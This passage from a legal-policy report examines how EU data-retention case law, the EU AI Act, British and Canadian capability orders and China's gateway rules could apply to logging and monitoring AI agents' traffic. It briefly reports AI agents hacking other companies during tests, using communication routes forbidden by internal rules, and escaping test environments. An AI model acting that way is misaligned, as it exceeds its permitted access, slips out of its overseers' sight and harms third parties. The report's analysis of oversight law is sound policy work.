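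Governments argue that investigators cannot do what the CJEU's targeting rule requires. Police do not know before a murder which phone's location they will need. Once they have a suspect, they can order a provider to preserve data ("quick freeze"), but the provider may already have deleted it. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that Eurojust and Europol, the EU's agencies for judicial and police cooperation, warn that this happens routinely. Estonia considers targeted retention technically impractical, and Slovakia thinks the present law neglects the rights of crime victims.

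This argument is at least as strong for agents. An agent can complete an attack in minutes, and a freeze order issued a month later preserves nothing if nobody kept a record. Investigators may also need such a record to find out whether the operator intended the attack or lost control of the agent.

The evidence for blanket retention is thin. In a 2020 study for the European Commission, police could not give reliable figures on how often retained data had decided a case. A 2026 study of 11 countries, described by Mildebrath and González Vidal, found that crime fell after states introduced retention, but only after a year or more. The drop appeared to come from deterrence rather than arrests. This result applies only partly to AI agents. Fear of discovery may stop people from using agents for crime, but it can prevent malfunctions only by making operators more careful.

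Figures from 2011 suggest that long retention adds little. About 70% of the data police requested was at most three months old, and about 90% was at most six months old. Most governments still favour about a year. Opponents of blanket retention prefer to rely on quick freeze and the data companies already keep for their own purposes.

In an opinion of 3 September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the CJEU, proposed a way to resolve this dispute. The opinion concerns a Belgian law under which providers keep traffic data to combat fraud, malicious use of networks and breaches of network security. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would extend the reasoning of the 2024 ruling to all traffic and location data. States could then order general retention for any purpose listed in the ePrivacy Directive, as long as technical barriers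 prevented anyone from combining the categories of data at any point during the retention period.

Mondaq's *AG Opinion Flags New Data Retention Compliance Risks For Irish Telecoms* sums up the change as a move from asking only which data companies keep to also asking how they keep them. Szpunar still found the Belgian law unlawful because it required no such separation and let providers decide in some circumstances which data they needed and how long to keep them.

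His opinion does not bind the judges, who had not ruled by 20 November. Berthélémy and Lund object that he would lower the standard because states refuse to follow the case law. They have a point, because the CJEU has always treated retention itself as an interference. But if the separation were real, the stored data would reveal less, and the CJEU has already accepted that argument for IP addresses.

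### Agent traffic on the scale

Whether an agent's traffic reveals private life depends on who uses the agent and for what. The architecture firm's purchase of a monitor reveals almost nothing about anyone. If one of the firm's employees used an agent at home, the list of services it contacted might include a pharmacy, a debt adviser and a divorce lawyer. The CJEU was worried about this kind of profile in 2014, and an agent may visit more services in an hour than its user would in a day. It may also open pages the user would never have chosen, so some conclusions drawn from the list would be wrong, which makes the data less reliable for police but not much less intrusive.

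Traffic between two companies' agents also has some protection. The ePrivacy Directive covers the confidentiality of communications on public networks and expressly protects companies as subscribers. An order requiring either company's internet provider to keep their traffic data therefore falls under the CJEU's rules, even if software wrote every message.

EU telecommunications law applies less clearly to a platform that relays messages between agents. The law covers messages involving companies if people act for the companies or take part on at least one side. If agents write on both sides, the platform could argue that no person takes part. The counterargument would be that the employee who instructed the agent acts through it, as a person does when scheduling an automatic email.

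Companies have weaker privacy rights than individuals. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a tax authority's demand for a copy of a server interfered with the rights of the companies using it. But the court found the demand justified, and it gave the state more latitude because the demand concerned companies. EU data protection law covers only people. An exchange of part numbers and prices between two agents may contain no personal data, but the firm's messages about a client's house would contain some.

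A government probably could not avoid the rules for communications providers by placing the duty on model providers instead, where personal data is involved. In 2020 the CJEU applied the same ban on general retention to companies that host data, relying on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the Charter. A duty on the architecture firm to log its own agent's actions is different because the firm would be recording its own dealings, not its customers' communications. None of the retention cases concerned such a duty, and the EU's AI Act already requires logs from some AI systems.

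*SpaceNet* suggests that the CJEU would reject the argument that a duty limited to AI agents is targeted because it leaves out all other traffic. Germany's law excluded email but was still not targeted, because it covered everyone who used the remaining services. Using an agent is an ordinary activity and does not show whether the user has any connection with serious crime.

A narrower criterion would have a better chance in court. A law could cover agents equipped with hacking tools, or operators whose agents had already broken into other systems. Both groups have an objective connection to computer crime. The offences would have to be serious, and a court would want evidence that the group was more dangerous. A harmless agent can acquire a dangerous tool during a task, so the law would also have to specify when the duty begins.

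Szpunar's approach would suit a registry that kept operators' names apart from agents' activity, but not a log meant to reconstruct what an agent did. Someone monitoring an agent needs to see which operator ran it, which tools it called and in what order, and watertight separation would prevent this data from being combined.

A state could order general retention of agents' traffic data for a limited time if it could show a serious threat to national security, such as good evidence that agents were preparing to attack power grids. The July attack on one company probably would not be enough by itself. Even if retention were justified, the state could not have all the data sent to its intelligence agencies under *Privacy International*.

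The 2020 ruling also restricts automated searches of everyone's traffic data. A state may order them only against a threat to national security and for a limited time. The search criteria must be specific, reliable and fixed in advance, which excludes models that keep learning. A person must also check each match. Even at the 1% error rate of one of the stronger methods that Li and colleagues tested, staff on a network with a million harmless agent runs a day would have to check 10,000 false alarms daily.

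### The Commission's plans in 2026

The European Commission has been considering a replacement for the 2006 directive since it set up an expert group on police access to data in 2023. The group wanted common rules on retention, and in June 2025 the European Commission (2025) published a roadmap in which it promised to study their likely effects. The Commission claimed that 85% of criminal investigations relied on electronic evidence. Bird & Bird's *Time to revisit data retention?* reports that a public call for evidence drew more than 5,000 responses, many of them strongly opposed.

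The Commission planned to finish the study by March 2026 and said it might propose a law by the end of June. When González Vidal and Mildebrath wrote in July, the Commission had not published the study, and a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential state had reservations. Most governments still supported new rules. According to heise online's *Data Retention*, the Commission and most states read the 2024 ruling as making retention possible again. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, says the ruling cannot justify general retention of revealing traffic and location data.

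For agents, the most important choice is which companies a new law would cover. The expert group and many governments want to include messaging services and other internet communications providers. The data protection board has warned against extending the retention duty to every present and future company that handles data, because this could amount to mass surveillance. Microsoft has suggested exempting business-only providers where the duty would be disproportionate. This could leave out much of the traffic between companies' agents.

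Under the roadmap, the Commission is also to explore by 2027 how authorities could lawfully intercept communications across borders, according to eucrim's *Commission Roadmap on Access to Data for Law Enforcement Purposes*, and it is working on access to encrypted data. The e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, already lets authorities in one state order a service provider in another to preserve or produce electronic evidence, but only if the provider has kept the data.

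In its account of Europe's security, the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), dated 4 November, lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" alongside Russian attacks and extreme drought. The Commission could cite such attacks to support a retention law, but under the CJEU's case law it would still have to justify keeping data about the many operators whose agents had not attacked anyone.

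## Logging and inspection under the EU AI Act

The CJEU's retention rulings concern companies that carry or store other people's messages, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates companies that develop, sell or use AI. The Act requires logs only for "high-risk" AI systems, and only from December 2027. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, on which most agents run. No article expressly requires agent traffic to take a particular path, but several could lead companies to choose one.

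### When an office agent becomes high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. Annex III includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, but not buying office equipment.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A system on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

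Suppose the architecture firm is in Belgium and buys a newly released agent in January 2028. The agent orders equipment and books trains. In March the firm tells it to read 200 job applications and rank the best ten.

Whether the agent was high-risk from the start depends on how its seller presented it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. Under these, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless the seller excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. If the seller's brochure shows the agent sorting CVs, the seller is the "provider" of a high-risk system and the firm is its "deployer", even if the terms contain a disclaimer.

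If the seller did exclude recruitment throughout, the firm changes the system's intended purpose by using it on applicants. The Act then treats the firm as the provider, which has much heavier duties. The 2026 amendments normally require the original seller to help such a firm with documents and technical access, but not if the seller clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The firm would therefore probably have to meet its new duties without the seller's help.

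The Act exempts some minor uses, such as narrow procedural tasks, but never a system that profiles people. Ranking applicants would normally count as profiling. Other cases are less clear. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%, although the study predates the final text of the Act.

### Whose logs must exist

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer (European Commission, *Article 12*). The article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, so the seller of a recruitment agent has to work out which events to log.

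Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep these logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Either the seller or the firm will hold most of the logs, depending on whose computers the agent runs on. A firm that has become the provider must also make sure the logging works.

For the hiring round, a useful log would show which applications the agent opened, which tools it called, how it ranked the candidates and whether an employee changed the ranking. If the agent then buys a monitor, it is less clear whether the firm must log that too. The Act classifies the whole system, not each task, but Article 12 requires only logging that suits the system's intended purpose. The firm could reasonably leave out an unrelated purchase, and it could avoid the question by using a separate agent for recruitment.

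Commentators disagree about how detailed the logs must be. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests engineering records, such as a log of the model's inputs and outputs and an identifier for each run. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that system-level logs are insufficient where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from poor delegation or oversight. The paper describes these failures fairly, but Article 12 covers events that the system records automatically, so an employee's unwritten reasons for accepting a ranking seem to fall outside it.

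National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety law, can obtain the logs from a provider by making a reasoned request. They can also demand documents and datasets, inspect premises without notice and, under certain conditions, see source code. The Act does not entitle them to a live copy of the traffic.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release. Where relevant, this includes analysing how the system interacts with other AI systems. Deployers may supply some of the data.

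Under Article 73 the provider must report a serious incident to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the agent had rejected every applicant over 50, the seller might have to report it as unlawful discrimination. If the firm discovers such an incident first, it must tell the seller and the authority.

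The duty to report depends on a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this link is hard to establish for agents, because the harm may result from the model, a tool and the deployer's settings combined, and different companies hold the evidence. Companies that supply tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, so their cooperation depends largely on contracts. The agent's seller might have no right to see a tool server's log, even if it is the best evidence of what went wrong.

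### The Commission's powers over model developers

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and these already apply. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. This office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. They submit the reports through an upload platform called EU SEND, according to the Commission.

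Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had three main powers over these developers:

- Article 91 lets it request documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. This could include existing logs of an incident.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through the model's software interface or to its source code.
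- Article 93 lets it require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before it can require a developer to reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the EU.

The maximum fine for ignoring or misleading the Commission is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

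The 2026 amendments also extended the AI Office's authority over AI systems built by the same company, or group of companies, as the underlying model. The Office can inspect premises and interview people when supervising these systems. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including certain Annex III systems. Two similar AI agents for office work could therefore have different supervisors, depending on whether the model's developer or another company built them. If a company refuses to let inspectors in, the Commission can fine it but must rely on national authorities for any use of force.

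The AI Office may also lack the staff to use these powers widely. It reportedly had 125 employees in late 2025, only some of whom worked on enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues note that METR, which mainly tests the risks of AI agents, had 30 employees for that narrower task.

### The first requests for information

Shortly before the new powers took effect, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their models' hacking incidents before making them public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The models had attacked other companies during tests. Article 73 did not yet apply, and it would have covered these attacks only if the models were part of a high-risk system on the market. The duties on developers of the most capable models are broader and cover risks that arise during development.

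The Commission sent its first binding requests in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a spokesman had confirmed requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and describes two groups of them. One group covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and Mondaq gives the figure of more than 30 only for this group. It is therefore unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

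The incidents behind the safety requests involved agents' communication routes. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing a heise online report, says that OpenAI's models had used websites and communication routes that internal rules prohibited. They had reportedly communicated through RubyGems, a platform where programmers share code, before the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself.

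The Commission at first named none of the recipients. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request does not mean a company has broken the law. The Commission could learn from the replies what developers record about their agents, but Article 91 gives it no power to make them record more.

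### Could the Act require a particular channel?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes close to mentioning monitored channels for agent traffic. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists "specialised communication protocols" for agents as an example of a safety measure, alongside incident-monitoring tools and ways to identify models. It also commits signatories to monitor their own models inside the AI systems they supply or run, and suggests privacy-preserving logging as one method.

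Gardhouse and colleagues stress that the code does not require these protocols, because each developer chooses the measures it considers appropriate. The code itself is voluntary, and developers may comply with the Act in other ways. By mid-2026, 24 developers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

Article 93 gives the Commission a better argument. If one developer's agents kept escaping from their test environments, the Commission could require the developer to use a recorded gateway as a way to reduce the risk. If the developer offered to use one during talks with the AI Office, the Commission could make that commitment binding. This use of the article seems plausible for agents that the developer runs on its own servers. The requirement would not bind the architecture firm, and it could not control an agent that already ran on a model downloaded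 to the firm's computer.

For high-risk systems, a duty to use a channel could also come from the seller's instructions, which must explain how to collect and store the logs and which the deployer must follow. A seller could specify that deployers run the agent only through its gateway. They would then arguably have a legal duty to use a channel that a private company had chosen. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the duty to follow instructions clearly extends to setting up complex oversight mechanisms, but their doubt applies less here because connecting to a ready-made gateway is much simpler.

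Technical standards are less likely to create such a duty. European standards bodies expected to finish the standards for high-risk systems by the end of 2026. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, but it may choose another method. If the standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can issue its own specifications, but a company may still use an alternative if it shows that the alternative is at least equivalent.

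US record-keeping rules led many brokers to block channels they could not record. The Act also puts less pressure on companies than those rules do, because it does not require a company to keep logs it does not control. But a seller whose agent could do most of its work without leaving a record would struggle to satisfy Article 12, and a gateway might be the cheapest way to comply.

### What a deployer may record

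The firm cannot record everything as a precaution, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for keeping any log that contains personal data. For the logs that Article 26 requires, that basis can be the firm's legal obligation to keep them. For anything more, the firm would usually have to show that its legitimate interests outweigh those of the people in the log. It must also define its purpose, collect no more data than it needs and delete the data when it no longer needs them. The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise.

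The firm could fairly easily justify logging the agent's ranking and the qualifications it considered. Copying every application into the log would be harder to justify because the firm already has the applications in its recruitment files, especially if a covering letter mentioned an illness.

The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such assessments suit systems that use data in fairly stable ways, whereas nobody can fully predict what an agent will read. A log that copies whatever the agent reads makes the problem worse. The firm could reduce it by recording tool names and times by default and keeping content only for steps that affect a candidate.

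The log records employees' instructions to the agent, so employees also have rights. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an engineer whose employer read his private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The national courts should have checked whether the employer had warned him in advance about the monitoring, had good reasons for it and could have used a less intrusive method. The AI Act separately requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

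The ePrivacy Directive generally prohibits anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing messages on public networks without the users' consent, even when the messages contain no personal data. A firm is a party to the messages its agent exchanges with a shop, so this rule should not stop it from logging them, although some national laws restrict secret recording even by a participant. An outside gateway company that stored the messages for its own purposes would have a much weaker defence. A law ordering such a company to store all its customers' traffic would have to meet the CJEU's limits on blanket retention.

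## Capability orders to individual companies in the United Kingdom and Canada

Most of the duties described so far apply to a class of companies, such as carriers, brokers or model developers, but a government can also order a single company to change its systems. The United Kingdom has used such a power against Apple, and in early December 2026 Canada's Parliament was close to passing a bill to create a similar one. In both countries the order specifies what the company must be able to do, but investigators still need a warrant or similar authorisation to obtain anyone's data.

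### The British technical capability notice

Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a telecommunications operator a "technical capability notice", which requires it to build or keep the means of helping investigators who later present a warrant. Parliament amended the Act in 2024, and Part 9 now also lets the Home Secretary give a notice to one operator so that another has the capability. This is useful when the company that deals with customers does not control the system that holds their data.

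The term "telecommunications operator" includes anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in the UK, or who controls a telecommunications system at least partly in the UK. Telecommunications services include those that help people create, manage or store messages, such as email and cloud storage. In 2024 Parliament added companies that control a system abroad if someone else uses it to serve people in the UK.

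A notice may impose only the kinds of obligation listed in regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The UK government first drafted these regulations as *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2017*. The obligations include delivering intercepted messages in near real time and removing encryption that the operator itself applied. Unlike CALEA, the British Act has no exception for a carrier that lacks the information needed to decrypt. The Home Secretary need only consider whether removing the encryption is technically feasible and what it would cost.

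Before giving a notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company and decide that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, then reviews that decision. If the commissioner refuses approval, the Home Secretary can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the Judicial Commissioners, to decide. The company can request a further review and need not comply until that review ends. Under the 2024 amendments, however, it may not make changes during the review that would reduce the government's existing access. The Home Secretary can also order a company to give advance warning of such changes.

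A company may not reveal that it has received a notice, or what the notice requires, without the Home Secretary's permission. A notice can go to a company abroad and require work there. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, British courts can enforce a notice against a foreign company if the notice supports interception or access to traffic data.

Suppose investigators suspect the architecture firm's London office of serious fraud. To read its agent's messages in transit, they would need an interception warrant, which a minister issues and a Judicial Commissioner approves. A notice to the model provider would only ensure that the provider could carry out the warrant.

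### Apple's encrypted backups

Apple's Advanced Data Protection (ADP) is an optional setting that applies end-to-end encryption to backups, photos, notes and other files in iCloud storage, so that only the user can decrypt them. When ADP is off, Apple keeps the keys and can answer lawful requests for the data.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had given Apple a notice demanding access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection (ADP), including data belonging to users outside the UK. Apple responded that month by withdrawing ADP from new British users. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* notes that iMessage, FaceTime and stored health data kept their end-to-end encryption. Apple said it had never built a back door and never would. But Apple now held the keys to the backups of British customers who would have turned ADP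 on, so investigators with a warrant could obtain more than before.

Apple also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. The Home Office asked the tribunal to hold the first hearing, on 14 March 2025, entirely in secret and to leave it out of the public listings. According to Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings*, the judges called this "a truly extraordinary step". In April they publicly confirmed that Apple had brought a case, without confirming the notice itself.

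The Home Office said that it did not want blanket access to ADP data and that investigators would need separate authorisation for each account (Silicon UK, *Court Rejects UK Government Bid For Secrecy On Apple Case*). This answers the fear that officials could browse everyone's files, but not Apple's objection that it would have to weaken the encryption of users whom nobody was investigating. The Strasbourg court accepted a similar objection in *Podchasov*.

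President Trump and members of Congress objected that the notice would expose Americans' data. According to Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*, Britain dropped the demand later in 2025, then issued a new notice limited to users in Britain. By early August 2026, Apple had challenged the new notice too.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the Home Office had given Apple a technical capability notice. The government had refused to confirm or deny the notice, but the judges held that the government had not shown that disclosure would harm national security, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. Rebel News' *Tribunal tells Home Office it can no longer hide its secret Apple* adds that the judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or their advisers had authorised press briefings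 about the notice.

The ruling did not cancel the notice or reveal its terms. ADP remains unavailable in the UK. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy'* says the tribunal is expected to hold a final hearing in 2027. The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International are also challenging the power to issue such notices.

### Canada's Bill C-22

Canadian judges can already authorise police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) to intercept communications, but most companies have no duty to maintain systems capable of interception. Pavilons (2026) explains in *Bill C-22 embraced by law enforcement* that the existing duty comes from a 1995 licence condition that covers only voice telephony.

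The government first tried to fill the gap in June 2025 with Bill C-2, a border bill. It would also have let police demand some customer information without a warrant from "any person who provides services to the public", as Mondaq's *Bill C‑22* recounts. After strong opposition, the government introduced a separate lawful-access bill, C-22, on 12 March 2026. C-22 limits warrantless demands to asking a telecommunications company whether someone is a customer.

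Under Part 2 of Bill C-22, which deals with capabilities, the cabinet could make regulations for classes of "core providers". According to CityNews' *MPs get an earful from opponents of ‘lawful access’ bill* (2026), these are expected to be mainly large telecommunications and satellite companies. The public safety minister could also give an order to any "electronic service provider", core or not. The text that the House of Commons passed in June, published by the Parliament of Canada, defines an electronic service as one that involves, among other things, creating, storing, processing or transmitting information in electronic form. The provider must serve people in Canada or do some of its business there.

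A ministerial order could require the company to:

- build, test and maintain the ability to extract information and give it to authorised officials;
- install and operate equipment that may enable those officials to obtain information;
- notify the minister about these capabilities and equipment;
- keep categories of metadata for up to six months.

The last power does not cover content, web browsing history or social media activity, but it could still force a company to create new records. Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor and critic of the bill, reports in *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026) that Public Safety officials told senators that limiting retention to metadata providers already collect would undermine one of the bill's key goals. He reports that a Senate committee then defeated such a limit.

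Before making an order, the minister must hear from the company and consider its costs, the effect on its users, and privacy and cybersecurity. The Intelligence Commissioner, who is independent of the minister, must approve the order, which can last no more than two years. The company can challenge it in the Federal Court after giving the minister 15 days' notice. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026) shows that a committee added the two-year limit and required the minister to send approved orders to the agency that reviews Canada's intelligence services. The committee had little time to debate its changes. BetaKit's *Bill C-22 passes third reading after Liberals adopt measures to limit debate* reports that a government motion kept the committee sitting past midnight and barred new amendments.

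Two Canadian provisions protect encryption. A company need not comply with any part of an order that would make it introduce a "systemic vulnerability", meaning a credible risk that outsiders could access secure information. The definition excludes risks that relate only to people already subject to a warrant. The House committee also copied CALEA's exception for companies that lack the means to decrypt. Under that wording, Canada probably could not demand what Britain reportedly demanded of Apple, since Apple does not hold the keys to data protected by ADP.

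The wording leaves a gap, however. An order might require a messaging company to copy messages on the user's device before encrypting them, which involves no decryption. Such copying might count as a systemic vulnerability, but the company would have to establish that. Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment to close the gap by barring orders that circumvent or weaken electronic protection, but the Senate rejected it by 49 votes to 13. Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, points out that one opponent called the amendment both harmful to police and unnecessary. He also notes that the bill applies CALEA's wording to messaging services, which Congress had left out of CALEA.

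Apple, Meta and the chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives have criticised Bill C-22, and the messaging service Signal says it would leave Canada rather than weaken its privacy protections. A lawyer quoted in Western Standard's *Justice Centre warns Bill C-22 threatens Canadians’ online privacy* objects that officials could inspect business premises without a warrant. The government replies that Part 2 creates no new power to intercept communications and gives officials no direct access to companies' systems, according to committee evidence from the House of Commons of Canada.

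The Senate passed the bill with amendments on 3 December 2026, by 58 votes to 6. The most important amendment would require the cabinet and the minister to be satisfied that each obligation is necessary and proportionate. The government had opposed this requirement in committee, so it may not become law.

On 4 December the minister, Gary Anandasangaree, gave notice of his response to the Senate's amendments. According to HeadTopics' *Gary Anandasangaree Rejects Key Senate Amendments to Bill C-22*, he accepted amendments that would ban forcing companies to install government surveillance tools in their systems and require consultation with technical experts if a company asks. He rejected an amendment requiring annual statistics on orders for customer information, which belong to another part of the bill. The Commons was due to debate his response the following week. The bill could become law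 before the holiday break if the Senate then gave way.

### Companies that run or connect agents

A company that forwards messages between agents would almost certainly be a telecommunications operator under the British Act. The Act defines communications to include signals between things, so the messages count even if no person reads them.

The model provider has a better argument for staying outside the Act, but a court would probably still include it. The provider could argue that it takes part in the conversation with its customer and carries nothing for anyone else. However, the Act covers services that facilitate the creation of communications, and the provider's model helps the customer write emails and orders that are then sent over the internet.

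The architecture firm could fall within the British definition because it controls an office network, which is a telecommunications system. The firm is very unlikely to receive a notice, since the regulations do not require companies with fewer than 10,000 customers to maintain a permanent interception capability.

The Canadian definition clearly covers the model provider and the agent network. It may also cover the architecture firm, because designing a house for a Canadian client involves creating and sending electronic drawings. Anandasangaree told senators the term was "deliberately broad", according to Juno News' *Liberal surveillance bill could reach banks, dating apps, AI and more*.

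The limits on metadata would restrict what Canada could make these companies log. The bill defines content as the "substance, meaning or purpose" of information, and the name of the tool an agent calls often reveals its purpose. The pages the agent opens may also count as the firm's browsing history, because the bill's definition of a person includes a corporation. A retention order could safely cover account numbers, times and volumes, but these would have limited use for reconstructing what an agent did.

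Either government could try to make an agent network route its messages through a point where the network can copy them. Canada's power to require equipment would support this, although the ban on government surveillance tools might limit it to the company's own gateway. Both powers exist to help officials use warrants and similar authorisations, so a minister could not use them just to monitor all agents for malfunctions. Britain comes closer to general monitoring, because its intelligence agencies can get warrants to intercept overseas communications in bulk, and a notice can support those warrants.

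The order would also bind only the company that received it. If the architecture firm moved its agent to another provider or to a model on its own computer, a notice to the old provider would no longer cover the agent's traffic.

### Speed, secrecy and users elsewhere

Orders to individual companies have two advantages over a fixed list of companies such as CALEA's. A minister can use them to address a new technology without waiting for a new statute or an industry-wide rule. The Canadian government also argues that they spare small businesses from building systems that police may never need.

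A capability order still takes time, because the minister must consult, a commissioner must approve the order, and the company must then design and test the change. Such an order could prepare a model provider for future investigations, but it would do little to stop an attack that agents complete in a weekend.

An order to a single large provider can change the security of millions of customers, and a future order to a popular model provider could affect every firm whose agents use it. The approval process must therefore weigh the interests of people who do not know about the order and cannot speak for themselves.

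Governments defend secrecy by arguing that criminals would avoid a service if they knew police could tap it. This argument is strong in the case of AI agents because their operators can easily switch models. But secrecy also keeps independent engineers from checking whether an access system is safe, and the Salt Typhoon intrusions showed that such systems hold information foreign spies want.

The secrecy rule in Canada's Bill C-22 binds both a company that receives an order and people "acting on its behalf", which implies that the company may involve some such people. A critic quoted in Research Money's *Federal Bill C-22 will facilitate cybertattacks on firms* fears that a small company could not consult a lawyer or IT specialist about an order, which therefore seems overstated. Still, a small company would have to judge a difficult security question with much less help than Apple has.

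The bill relies mainly on independent review to address secrecy. But Geist (2026) reports in *The Lawful Access Two-Headed Surveillance Monster* that the review agency told a House committee in the spring that it lacked the access it needed. The House later required the minister to send the agency each approved order and the information behind it. That should help, though the minister sends these only after the commissioner has approved the order.

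An order's effects abroad are the hardest to contain, because technology companies tend to sell the same product everywhere. A provider may change the product for all its customers, build a separate version for one country, or withdraw a feature there, as Apple did. Limiting the second notice to British users partly contained these effects, but Apple maintains that any back door would weaken security for everyone. Pressure from Washington, rather than a court ruling, had ended the earlier, broader demand. A company without a powerful government's support would have had to rely on the tribunal, which, nearly two years after the first notice, had still not ruled on whether either notice was lawful.

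## China's state gateways and its registration plan for AI agents

Since 1996, China has required any computer network in the country that connects directly to a foreign network to use an international channel of the national public telecommunications network. This rule is much older than British or Canadian capability orders, and it applies to everyone, while each of those orders changes one company's systems. The rule does not mention AI agents, but it covers their traffic because it covers everything that crosses the border. In May 2026 the government added plans to register agents and give them a common protocol, but most of these plans are not yet binding.

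### One way out of the country

The State Council, China's cabinet, made the gateway rule and kept it in the latest revision of its *Interim Administrative Regulations of the People's Republic of China on International Networking* (2024). Article 6 forbids anyone to build or use another channel. Other articles require users to connect through an access network, which must connect through one of the "interconnected" networks that reach the border directly. Nobody may create a new interconnected network without the State Council's approval.

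An access provider needs a licence, which the authorities must withdraw if the provider no longer has suitable equipment, staff and security systems. The Ministry of Information Industry's *Administration of International Communications Gateway Exchanges Measures* (2002) set out separate procedures for establishing, running and closing the gateways. In practice, three state-owned carriers, China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile, run the gateways, so the government needs the cooperation of very few companies.

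Police can order anyone who breaks the rule to disconnect and can also fine them up to 15,000 yuan (about $2,100), according to Sabio's (2025) translation in *Provisional Regulation of the People’s Republic of China*. They can also confiscate illegal earnings, which may be far more than the fine. In 2023 police in the city of Chengde reportedly took more than 1 million yuan that a programmer had earned by working for a foreign company over an unapproved connection.

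Many such cases involve a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that hides which foreign sites a user visits. Police have fined VPN users even though the wording gives them a reasonable defence. The measures that implement the regulation define an international channel as the physical channel, and VPN traffic on an ordinary broadband line still leaves China through the state's cables.

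In January 2017 the industry ministry tightened the limits on private networks with a notice that forbids companies to set up or lease cross-border lines, including VPNs, for business without approval. A company that needs a private connection can lease an international line from a state carrier. The carrier must keep a file on the customer and tell it that the line is for internal office use only. The customer may not sell telecommunications services by using the line to link data centres or online platforms.

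Suppose the architecture firm opens an office in Shanghai and runs its agent on a server at its foreign headquarters. The Shanghai staff could reach the agent over a leased line, because this is internal office use. If the firm let Chinese clients use the agent over the same line, it might exceed what the carrier may allow.

The regulation specifies which route the firm must use, but it does not require the gateway operators to record or inspect the traffic. Recording and inspection come under other laws and systems, including the filters known abroad as the Great Firewall, which work largely at these gateways. But TLS hides the content of the agent's messages unless one end of the connection supplies it. And if the Shanghai office switched to a Chinese model and bought from Chinese shops, its agent's traffic might never reach an international gateway.

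### What the May 2026 Opinions propose

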